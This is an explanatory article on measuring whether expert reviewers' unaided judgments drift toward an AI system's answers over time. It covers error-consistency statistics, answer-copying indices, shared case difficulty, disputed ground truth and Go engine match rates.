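# Measuring whether expert reviewers' unaided judgments drift toward AI over time

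## What drift toward AI means and why it matters for human review

Drift toward AI means that experts' unaided judgments come to resemble an AI system's answers more closely over time. It matters wherever an organisation relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes, because reviewers who have come to judge as the AI does will tend to miss those mistakes.

Suppose a radiologist has read mammograms with the same detection software for three years. The software marks suspicious areas on the image, and she decides whether to call the patient back. Even when she reads a new film with the software off, her experience of what it marks and what it leaves unmarked may have changed where she looks and what she counts as suspicious. If she now tends to overlook the same lesions as the software, her hospital has a weaker second check than it supposes, and her accuracy figures may look no different from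 before.

### Why a second checker has to fail differently

Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and the expert reviewer who checks it is wrong on 20%. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases. The reviewer then gets right four out of five of the cases that the AI gets wrong. If the error rates stay the same but the errors overlap more, the reviewer catches fewer of the AI's errors. She catches half of them if both are wrong on 5% of cases and none if both are wrong on 10%, although she is still right on 80% of all cases.

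Some overlap in errors is normal even between checkers who have never met. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same anti-missile program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss it with each other. They ran a million random tests on the programs. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, yet joint failures were substantially more common than they would be if the programs failed independently, and on some tests eight programs failed together. When asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the students gave very similar answers.

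Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put the point into a formula for computer-aided mammography. If a reader and the software search the film separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the films that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the reader. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Let 80% of cases be easy, with error rates of 5% for the AI and 10% for the reviewer, and let 20% be hard, with error rates of 30% and 60%. The totals are again 10% and 20%, and within each group the two err independently. Both are nonetheless wrong on 4% of cases, twice the figure that the totals alone suggest, and the reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors instead of 80%. Nobody has influenced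 anybody.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want hospitals to check how often a language model and their clinicians err on the same cases before adopting the model as a second reader. In their hypothetical audit, clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. Both err on 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers know of no hospital that has published such a count for its own unaided clinicians and a fixed model.

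Measurements from other settings suggest that people can catch AI errors that a second AI would miss. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 416 paid online raters tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Groups of three raters working without help were right and the AI model was wrong on 12.7% of all items. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, human and model errors correlated at 0.41, against 0.60 for the errors of two different models. These raters were not specialists, so the figures may not apply to radiologists. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), call such differences a requirement for effective human oversight of the kind set out in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and drift would gradually remove them.

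### Unaided judgment, exposure and drift

An unaided judgment is one that the reviewer makes and records without AI help on that case and without seeing the AI's answer. In radiology, second-reader mode can produce such judgments. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* describes this as a mode in which the radiologist interprets the scan first and only then looks at the AI's marks. In concurrent mode, the marks are visible from the start, so none of the radiologist's conclusions count as unaided.

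Recording the reviewer's unaided judgment is as important as having the reviewer judge first. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers told to look at the bare film first would always do so, and thought they might slip into the other procedure without noticing. Amoei and colleagues ask for a diagnosis to be entered in every case before the AI's answer appears, which ensures that the reviewer judges first. The AI should also answer without seeing the reviewer's judgment. Otherwise its answer may move toward the reviewer's, and a researcher could mistake the resulting agreement for human drift. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the model repeated all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

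Exposure is how much a reviewer has used a given AI system or seen its output. It is specific to a person and a system. The radiologist, for example, has three years of exposure to her hospital's software and perhaps none to a competitor's. A heavily exposed reviewer can still make unaided judgments, and studies of drift are about those judgments.

Defined more strictly, drift is a rise over time in the resemblance between reviewers' unaided judgments and an AI's answers. The cause can be anything, but the AI must stay the same, because an updated system's answers may become more like the reviewers' judgments, or its errors may shift into the cases that reviewers already find hard. Amoei and colleagues call any such loss of useful difference "complementarity drift", whether the reviewers or the AI changed. To isolate the change in the reviewers, researchers compare every round of judgments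 with one frozen version of the AI, the reference model.

### Three things that are not drift

Reliance means following an AI's advice while that advice is on the screen. Shi and colleagues showed some of their raters the model's three best candidate answers, in random order. Overall accuracy was about the same without this help (62.5%) as with it (61.7%). But on the questions the model alone got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Shi and colleagues present this as an observational comparison, not proof of cause, but it is consistent with a randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues. In that trial, physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Neither result shows how the same people would judge later without the AI.

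People can also agree more with one another when they use AI. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among five clinicians, corrected for chance, rose from 0.49 without AI to 0.61 with it. This change, too, was in the aided readings.

Reliance may also grow over time, which makes it easy to mistake for drift. Strigini and colleagues expected readers to change as they got to know the software, either becoming complacent about its prompts or getting better at spotting its failures. In a month-long study of conversations about misinformation, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week. Because they were talking with the AI when they agreed with it, this is evidence of growing reliance, which may or may not carry over to judgments made alone. Most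 experiments cannot show whether it does because they end within a single session, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out.

One study that did look further is a classroom experiment, revisited in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026). An AI tutor greatly improved students' practice scores but made no detectable difference to their scores on a later exam taken without it. This is one of the clearest examples of help that changes aided work without changing unaided performance. However, an exam score only counts mistakes, so it would not show whether the students' remaining mistakes had come to resemble the tutor's.

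Skill loss is a fall in unaided accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an example in which endoscopists working unaided detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterward. Skill loss need not bring a reviewer closer to the AI. In the earlier example, the AI errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 20%. If each case is a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, they agree on 74% of cases. If the reviewer's error rate rises to 30% and the errors stay independent, agreement falls to 66%. A reviewer can also drift without losing accuracy, if her error rate stays at 20% but more of her errors fall on cases the AI also gets wrong.

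Steady agreement, however high, is not drift either. Two judges who are each right on 95% of yes-or-no questions must agree on at least 90% of them from the start. Their errors can also overlap from the start. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) ran two AI models on cancers from an Australian screening programme where two radiologists read every film. The models detected 83% and 80% of the cancers that both radiologists had missed earlier, against 90% and 87% of the other cancers in the set. The cancers the radiologists had missed were therefore somewhat harder for the models too, although the researchers ran the models only afterwards and the models still found most of these cancers. In a report by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Dr. Song noted that radiologists had also missed about one-third of the cancers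 that an AI missed. These figures describe a starting level, and only a later measurement could show a rise.

### Why agreement might rise

Even a real rise in agreement with AI may have another cause. Reviewers gain experience, read new work and change jobs whether or not they use AI, so Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues argue that a before-and-after comparison is generally not enough, and that one has to know how similar people would have changed under a different history. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compared human moves in Go games from the last 300 years with the choices of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, a program far stronger than any person. The moves matched the algorithm's choices increasingly often over that period, although for nearly all of it there was no such program to imitate. The match rose steeply from 2017, when an algorithm of this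 kind became publicly available, and imitation is a serious possible explanation for that later rise.

AI influence means that reviewers judge differently because of what they have seen the AI do. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a study of medical trainees who received advice from an AI with a systematic bias and later repeated that bias in decisions they made without the AI. A hospital would most want to know whether its radiologist has picked up an AI's bias in this way.

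Shared training means that the reviewer and the AI learned from the same material. Amoei and colleagues note that a language model trained mostly on medical text by human authors may absorb the rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI code reviewers, which it says fail together when they share training data and have no outside standard to test against. Shared training mainly explains why agreement is high at the start. It can also raise agreement over time, for instance if younger reviewers join a department after studying the same literature the model was trained on.

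Common evidence means that reviewers and the AI respond to the same new facts or guidelines. For example, if a screening guideline changes and developers train a model on the new version, but radiologists take two years to adopt it, the radiologists' unaided decisions will move steadily toward the model's during those two years. Decisions by radiologists who had never used the software would shift in the same way.

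Reviewers may also drift toward the AI because they are learning. A good AI is usually right, so a person who improves will usually agree with it more. If the reviewer in the running example cuts her error rate from 20% to 10%, and her errors remain independent of the AI's, agreement rises from 74% to 82% while the share of cases on which both are wrong falls from 2% to 1%. Her review has improved, but someone tracking only agreement would be alarmed. Practice can be enough to produce this improvement. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters got better over time until the AI assistance no longer helped them.

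AI influence and genuine learning overlap, since a reviewer can learn something true from the AI. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats a move that AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as a prime example of knowledge that only a machine had. A player who studies that move, understands it and later finds a similar one alone has been influenced by AI and has also become a better player. Many players seem to have learned from AI in this way. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports noticeable improvement among players who study with AI programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

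The trainees in the medical study seem to have learned both good and bad judgments from the AI. They repeated its bias, and their later unaided accuracy was slightly higher on cases where it had been right. Repeating the bias harms human review and the accuracy gain helps it, but a single agreement score adds the two together.

Researchers look for drift in three kinds of record. Some compare answers case by case, checking whether the reviewer and the AI agreed and correcting for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Others pool many reviewers' choices and use diversity indices to see whether the distribution has narrowed and whether it has moved toward the AI's. A third group uses stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to examine how reviewers word their reasons. Any of these methods can show drift only if researchers repeat the measurement months or years later,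 with reviewers still working without the AI.

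## Agreement with AI answers the reviewers have not seen

The most direct test for drift compares a reviewer's answers with the AI's, case by case, on cases where she has not seen the AI's answer. This is difficult because researchers have to keep the AI's answer hidden from her and estimate how often two competent judges would agree even without drift.

### Running the test blind

Researchers first draw cases, ideally at random from the reviewer's ordinary work and without regard to the AI's answers. If a hospital tested its radiologist only on mammograms that the software had marked, she would soon notice that most of them showed something suspicious and would read the next one expecting the same.

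The reviewer reads each film with the software off and enters her answer in a record she cannot change later. It helps if she adds a probability, such as a 30% chance of cancer, because some of the measures below use it. The researchers then run the reference model on the same films, on a separate system without access to her notes, and compare the two sets of answers.

The reviewer's material should stay the same from round to round, and so should the model's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and the AI made its predictions without it. A reviewer who has the history one year but not the next may therefore move toward or away from the AI for reasons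 unrelated to exposure to AI.

The last step is to establish the truth for every case, including those where the reviewer and the AI agree. Asking for a third opinion only where they differ saves money but misses the errors they share. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) illustrates this in language models that answered the same questions in two languages. Of 11,401 pairs of matching answers, 225 were wrong, and comparing the answers could not have revealed any of them.

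The AI's answer must stay hidden from reviewers because people move toward it when they see it, and the test would then measure their reliance on the AI instead of their unaided judgment. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists reported probabilities closer to the AI's when they had its predictions, although their diagnoses were no better on average.

The AI's answer can reach a radiologist by accident. The software may have added a line to the patient's file or moved suspicious films to the top of the worklist. A colleague who saw the software's marks may have left a comment. The radiologist may also remember a film she read with the software a month ago. To limit the effect of memory, Agarwal and colleagues waited at least two weeks in one version of their experiment before showing a radiologist the same patient again under different conditions. In another version, radiologists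 gave their AI-assisted readings only after their unaided ones. A fixed order can also affect the results, because people may improve or tire as they go on, but the researchers found no effect of order on diagnostic quality, only that radiologists got faster.

### Why raw agreement misleads

With the answers in hand, the obvious figure to compute is raw agreement, the share of cases on which reviewer and AI give the same answer. But accurate judges agree with each other simply because they are accurate. On a question with two options they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this gives

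expected agreement = p_h × p_a + (1 − p_h) × (1 − p_a),

where p_h is the reviewer's accuracy and p_a is the AI's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, works out that two independent observers agree on about 60% of items even if each is right only 71.9% of the time. As the paper puts it, raw overlap mostly restates accuracy.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that takes this expected agreement out. They wanted to know whether neural networks that recognise objects make the same mistakes as people do, and they called the measure error consistency. It applies Cohen's κ, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

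κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means that the two judges' errors coincide as often as they would by chance, given their accuracies. A κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. Negative values mean that they tend to err on different cases.

In their results, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and about 0.07 between a person and a standard network on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Two networks of quite different design reached 0.79 in one comparison. A person's errors can therefore be almost unrelated to a machine's at the start, which leaves a lot of room for κ to rise. However, these were ordinary observers naming everyday objects shown for a fifth of a second, and experts reading medical images may start with a higher or lower κ.

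### Two histories with the same agreement

The reviewer in the earlier example is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and works with an AI that is right on 90%. Their errors are independent, so they agree on 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74% of cases. If researchers repeat the blind test some years later and find that agreement has risen to 82%, the rise could have come about in at least two ways.

In History A, the case of genuine learning described earlier, the reviewer is now right on 90% of cases, and her errors are still independent of the AI's. Expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%, which is what the researchers observe, so κ is 0.

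In history B, she is still right on 80% of cases, but the share on which both she and the AI are wrong has risen from 2% to 6%. The AI is wrong on 10% of cases, so it is now wrong alone on only 4%. She is wrong alone on 14%, and both are right on the remaining 76%. Agreement is 76% + 6% = 82%. Expected agreement is still 74%, because neither accuracy has changed, and

κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

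| | Start | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Both right | 72% | 81% | 76% |
| Only the AI wrong | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 18% | 9% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| Expected agreement | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Share of the AI's errors that the reviewer gets right | 80% | 90% | 40% |

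The hospital cares about the bottom row. In history A, the reviewer is right on nine in ten of the cases the AI gets wrong, and in history B on only two in five.

The more familiar use of Cohen's κ would not have distinguished the two histories. Medical studies usually apply it to the answers ("recall" or "do not recall") and estimate chance agreement from how often each reader gives each answer. Suppose that half the cases are positive and that both judges err equally often in either direction. Each judge then answers "recall" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and κ on the answers rises from 0.48 to 0.64 in both histories. It is therefore worth checking whether a paper computed its κ on answers or on errors.

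Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to read a value such as 0.31. Imagine that one judge copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of cases and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the copied fraction. Otherwise a correction factor comes in. With the AI as the one copied, and p_copy for the fraction, their formula becomes

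κ = p_copy × (1 − p_a² − (1 − p_a)²) / (1 − expected agreement).

For history B the factor is 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69, so p_copy is about 0.44. Her results look like those of someone who copied the AI on 44% of cases and was 72% accurate on the others. The formula is not symmetrical, so if the AI were copying from her, the same κ would correspond to 25%. The fraction is the amount of copying that would produce the same agreement, but the agreement could arise without any copying. Finding the actual cause requires comparator models and reviewers without exposure to the AI.

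In the same model, if the AI's answer leaks to the reviewer in one case in ten and she adopts it each time, κ rises from 0 to about 0.07. A small rise in κ is therefore a reason to check the blinding before considering other explanations.

### Several options, ratings and written opinions

Many expert questions have more than two possible answers. A pathologist choosing among five tumour types, for example, may name one wrong type while the AI names another. Error consistency counts this as agreement because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are always wrong, in different ways, would count as perfectly consistent. κ is undefined in that example, since expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero, but the objection holds for any pair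 that errs often without always being wrong.

In human review, if comparing the pathologist's and the AI's answers shows that they gave different wrong answers, the disagreement may prompt someone to take another look, but nothing prompts this if they gave the same wrong answer.

One simple measure is the same-wrong-answer rate, which is how often a reviewer and the AI choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, computed this rate for pairs of language models. On a set of 14,042 four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option on an average of 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the average across 349 models was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random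 choice.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that, of the people who get a question wrong, 70% choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the last. Two of these people, answering independently, will choose the same wrong option with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. An agreement rate of 60% would then be hardly surprising. Before attributing a high rate to drift, researchers need to know which wrong answers are common among reviewers who have never used the AI.

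People who investigate exam cheating have worked on this problem for decades, testing whether two students' answers match more often than honest work would explain. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) describes the general method. The investigator counts the questions on which the two students gave the same answer and estimates, for each question i, the probability π_i of a match without copying. If the questions are independent, the number of matches has mean Σπ_i and variance Σπ_i(1 − π_i), and an unusually high count suggests copying. Romero and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are known, a test that flags copying when the count is high detects it at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

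The methods differ mainly in how they estimate π_i. The ω index, which goes back to Wollack (1997), uses a model in which the chance of choosing each option depends on the student's ability θ:

P(option v on question i) = exp(ξ_iv + λ_iv θ) / Σ_h exp(ξ_ih + λ_ih θ).

The sum runs over all the options. ξ_iv describes how attractive an option is in general, and λ_iv describes how that attractiveness changes with ability, so a wrong answer that tempts weak students gets a high probability only for them. Wollack's index compares the count with a normal curve. The generalized binomial test of van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) instead uses the exact distribution of the count, a binomial distribution that allows a different probability for each question.

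The investigator can also treat one student's answers as fixed and calculate how likely the other student was to match them. This one-way version suits drift because the AI's answers are fixed and the reviewer's judgments may have moved. Suppose an uninfluenced reviewer would match the AI with probability 0.9 on each of 150 cases and 0.4 on each of another 50. The expected number of matches is 135 + 20 = 155, with a standard deviation of about 5. A reviewer with 168 matches is 2.6 standard deviations above that, and an uninfluenced reviewer would get 168 or more by luck about once in 200 times.

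In simulations based on twelve national exams in Colombia, Romero and colleagues found that the one-way ω index, in its normal-curve form, detected the most copying among the indices that kept to their stated rate of false alarms. They also warn that two students with very similar schooling may give similar answers without copying. The same caution applies to reviewers. Researchers also need to estimate the probabilities π_i from reviewers who have not been exposed to the AI, or from a time before it arrived. If they use colleagues who work with the same software, the baseline will already include the drift, and they will fail to detect it.

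Goel and colleagues took a different route and extended error consistency itself. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), keeps the form of κ but changes both of its ingredients. For observed agreement, they take the probability that each judge gives to each option, multiply the two judges' probabilities option by option, add up the products and average over cases. Expected agreement becomes

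p̄_1 × p̄_2 + (1 − p̄_1) × (1 − p̄_2) × average of 1/(number of options − 1),

where p̄_1 and p̄_2 are the average probabilities that the two judges give to the correct option. The last factor assumes that independent judges spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the judges only name an answer, researchers enter a probability of 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. For two options, this version gives exactly the κ of Geirhos and colleagues.

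If each case in history B has four options, expected agreement becomes 0.72 + 0.02/3 ≈ 72.7%. Both the reviewer and the AI are wrong on 6% of cases. If they choose the same wrong answer in all of those cases, they agree on 82% of cases overall and CAPA is 0.34. If they do so in only a third of them, they agree on 78% and CAPA is 0.20. Error consistency is 0.31 either way. CAPA assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, so, as with the simple same-wrong-answer rate, shared errors on one tempting option can be mistaken for a sign of similarity.

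Probabilities can show movement that the answers alone miss. If the AI gives a 95% chance of cancer and the reviewer goes from 55% to 80%, her answer is "cancer" both times, but the agreement score for that case rises from 0.55 to 0.77. However, confidence also affects the score. Two judges who both say 60% on a yes-or-no case score only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, although their opinions are identical. A reviewer who only grows more confident could therefore look more similar to a confident AI, so it is sensible to also report the version without probabilities.

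For ratings and measurements, researchers can instead correlate errors. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. The same method works for a radiologist and an AI that both estimate the size of a tumour. Their estimates will correlate strongly if both are reasonably accurate, because both follow the true size. If the researchers subtract the size that the pathologist later measured, they can see whether the two overestimate the same tumours. A few extreme cases can dominate such a correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between two language models' errors on rough numerical estimates, but only 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of items of extreme magnitude.

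Written opinions have no fixed list of answers. For short answers that either match a reference or don't, Goel and colleagues suggest counting identical answers and setting expected agreement to p_h × p_a, since two people are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. For longer opinions, a person or a program has to judge whether two points are the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, sorts pairs of review comments by whether they concern the same part of the paper, make the same criticism and cite the same evidence. The pairs come from two humans, a human and an AI, or two AIs. A study of drift could grade matches the same way and track how often the reviewer's criticisms match the AI's at each level. The human pairs would show how much overlap to expect among people reading the same paper.

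### When the two accuracies differ

Geirhos and colleagues note that κ corrects for accuracy but is not independent of it. The less accurate judge has to make some errors that the other does not, so raw agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p_h − p_a|. If the AI is 90% accurate and the reviewer 80%, raw agreement is at most 90% and κ is at most (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.62. At that maximum, the reviewer is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, so her review catches none of the AI's errors, even though a κ of 0.62 sounds moderate.

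The same κ also doesn't always mean the same loss. Suppose the reviewer in history B improves to 90% accuracy while she and the AI are still both wrong on 6% of cases. Agreement is now 92% and expected agreement 82%, so κ rises from 0.31 to 0.56. Her colleagues might well mistake this rise for further drift, but she still gets 40% of the AI's errors right and only makes fewer errors that the AI doesn't share.

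The measure is unreliable when accuracy is nearly perfect. Klein and colleagues show that κ is undefined if neither judge ever errs, and that it is 0 if exactly one of them never errs, no matter how the other performs. Screening programmes come close to this, since most films are normal and most readings are right. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess student research proposals and peer feedback, found a similar problem with related statistics. Chance-corrected agreement became unstable when nearly all reviews fell into one category, even though the raters hardly ever disagreed.

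Publishing the full table of cases (both right, only one wrong, both wrong) next to κ helps because readers can see which cell has moved. Choosing harder cases also helps. Klein and colleagues recommend an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%. They also recommend confidence intervals, because κ is noisy unless the test has many cases. They prove that the correction factor disappears if the judge who might be copied is right on exactly half the cases. For drift, that judge is the AI, so the reference model would be right on half the cases in an ideal test set.

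Such a set breaks the rule of drawing cases without regard to the AI's answers, and reviewers shouldn't know how the cases were chosen. A reviewer's overall accuracy on it is a poor guide to her accuracy in daily work. But if the researchers pick at random from the AI's errors and separately from its correct answers, the share of the AI's errors that she gets right still applies to her daily work.

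### Cases that everyone finds hard

Some mammograms are difficult for anyone because the tissue is dense or the cancer is tiny. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, shared difficulty alone raised the share of cases that both the reviewer and the AI got wrong from 2% to 4%, without changing the accuracy of either. They then agree on 78% of cases, so κ is (0.78 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.15, even though κ is 0 within the easy cases and within the hard cases.

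This is no accident of the numbers. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that error consistency can be rewritten as

κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement),

where the covariance is between a model's success on each item and the share of people who get that item right. It is a close relative of the covariance that Strigini and colleagues used for two readers who miss the same cancer. κ thus measures whether two judges find the same cases hard, and the reason can be the cases themselves.

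Shared difficulty does little harm to a study of drift if it stays constant, because it affects both the first and last measurements. But a change in the mix of cases can look like drift. If the error rates stay as they were in the example, but the hospital begins to receive more complicated referrals and hard cases go from 5% to 20% of the total, κ rises from 0.07 to 0.15 even though no one's judgment has changed. Researchers can prevent this by using the same anchor cases in every round, or new cases of matched difficulty.

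They can also account for difficulty in the baseline. In the example, suppose independent judges would agree on 78% of cases after allowing for differences in difficulty. If the reviewer then moves to history B and agreement reaches 82%, the adjusted figure is (0.82 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.18, compared with 0.31 without the adjustment. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) applies a finer version of this method to language models. It fits a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and counts only the remaining dependence between models' answers as excess. The measured similarity depends on the chosen baseline, so a study should name its baseline and preferably report more than one.

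The difficulty of a case should be measured on a separate group of people. If researchers call a case hard because the reviewer and AI they are studying both got it wrong, they adjust away the effect they are looking for. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* ran into this problem and treats its adjusted result as a lower bound. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which tests language models on mathematics exam questions, measures difficulty by the error rate of a nationwide cohort of human examinees. This rate predicted the models' accuracy on a question better than its point value or text length did. For drift, the separate group should be reviewers who have never used the AI, although the adjustment will hide drift if they have drifted too.

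*Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) uses a simulation that separates whether both raters are unsure about a case from whether their guesses on such cases tend to be right or wrong together. Shared difficulty explains why the radiologist and the software are both unsure about the same film, but it does not by itself explain why they would get the same films wrong within a group of equally hard ones. A rise in shared errors within such a group is therefore better evidence of drift than a rise in the overall κ.

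Goel and colleagues found that language models were only slightly more similar to one another on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not an important reason why more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is somewhat reassuring about the method, but it comes from comparing models with one another. People and AI systems may find quite different cases hard, so the overlap has to be measured separately for each profession and each system.

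### When the truth is in dispute

All these corrections require knowing who was right, which can be uncertain in expert work. Agarwal and colleagues explain that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether doctors order it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. A lesion that both the radiologist and the software overlook may never lead to a biopsy, so the records are weakest where shared errors occur. The researchers instead used the combined judgments of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, as the standard, and checked that their results held when they set the standard in other ways.

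If the reviewer and the AI are both right but the answer key is wrong, the researchers record a shared error that did not happen. Suppose the key is wrong on a random 2% of cases at the start of the running example, when the errors are independent. The share of cases on which both seem wrong then rises from 2% to 3.4%, and κ rises from 0 to about 0.07. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an audit that marked 5.5% of its items as possibly mislabelled. Leaving those items out changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong labels were not the main source of the overlap. A study of drift can run a similar check by having specialists mark doubtful cases and computing κ with and without those cases.

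The opposite mistake is more worrying because it hides drift. The specialists who set the standard may have used the same AI for years. If they now share half the errors the reviewer shares with it in history B, the researchers will score those errors as correct answers. The AI then seems 93% accurate and the reviewer 83%, they seem to be wrong together on only 3% of cases, and κ falls from 0.31 to 0.17. Kim and colleagues observed the same thing when they let one language model mark the answers of others. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

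The best protection is to check a random sample of the cases that both the reviewer and the AI called normal against a standard that does not depend on anyone's reading of the image, such as a biopsy or several years of follow-up. If only expert opinion is available, it should come from a panel of specialists who have had as little exposure to the AI as possible and who see neither its answer nor the reviewer's.

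## Match rates with a game engine and the size of the gap

Professional Go probably offers the longest usable record for studying drift. Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. Collectors have kept move-by-move records of professional games, so every move is a dated decision by a known expert in a position that anyone can recreate. The players normally decide without help from an engine, a program that plays the game and evaluates positions, so their moves are unaided judgments. A modern engine can score moves from 1950 and 2021 under identical conditions and can therefore serve as the reference model for the whole period.

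Go also has an unusually clear starting point for possible AI influence. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, showed professionals only its moves. From October 2017, open-source engines such as Leela Zero let anyone see the best move in any position and how much worse the alternatives were.

### Two ways to score a move

The match rate is the share of decisions in which a person chooses the option an engine ranks first. It is a form of raw agreement, applied to positions that may have hundreds of legal moves. A top-n match rate counts any choice among the engine's first n options, so a player who picks the engine's third choice adds to the top-3 rate but not to the match rate.

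The match rate treats every miss alike. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, proposed a measure that takes account of how bad the miss was, the Human-AI Gap. For decision number k, it is

Δ_k = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The gap is zero if the player chooses the engine's move and usually positive otherwise.

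Suppose the engine's first choice would give a player a 54% chance of winning. In that position, one player chooses a move that gives her a 53.8% chance, and another chooses one that gives him 46%. Both moves count as misses in the match rate, but their gaps are 0.2 and 8 percentage points. A player who replaces 8-point mistakes with 0.2-point ones plays much better, but his match rate stays the same.

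### Professional play before and after the engines

Shin, Kim and Kim used Leela Zero to score about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. Their records of match results cover 357 players. The average move lowered the player's win probability by 3.5 points, but the median drop was 1.7, because a minority of bad moves raises the average.

When the researchers averaged the gap over blocks of ten moves, they found an improvement in moves 1–50 and none in moves 51–140. They therefore used the first 50 moves to follow the gap over time. Stronger players may compete more in some months than in others, so they calculated each player's average gap for each month and fitted

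Δ_it = α_i + τ_t + ε_it,

where α_i is the usual level of player i, τ_t is the part common to all players in month t, and ε_it is whatever remains. The values of τ_t show the trend with differences between players taken out. They changed little in the nineteen months after AlphaGo's victory and fell clearly once open-source engines were available.

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from seeing how an engine evaluates alternatives, not from its moves alone. Professionals on military service did not improve, as in the Korean army comparison described earlier. The timing could also mean that players needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. Leela Zero both scored the moves and was one of the programs the players could study, so some of the fall may reflect a preference for its particular moves.

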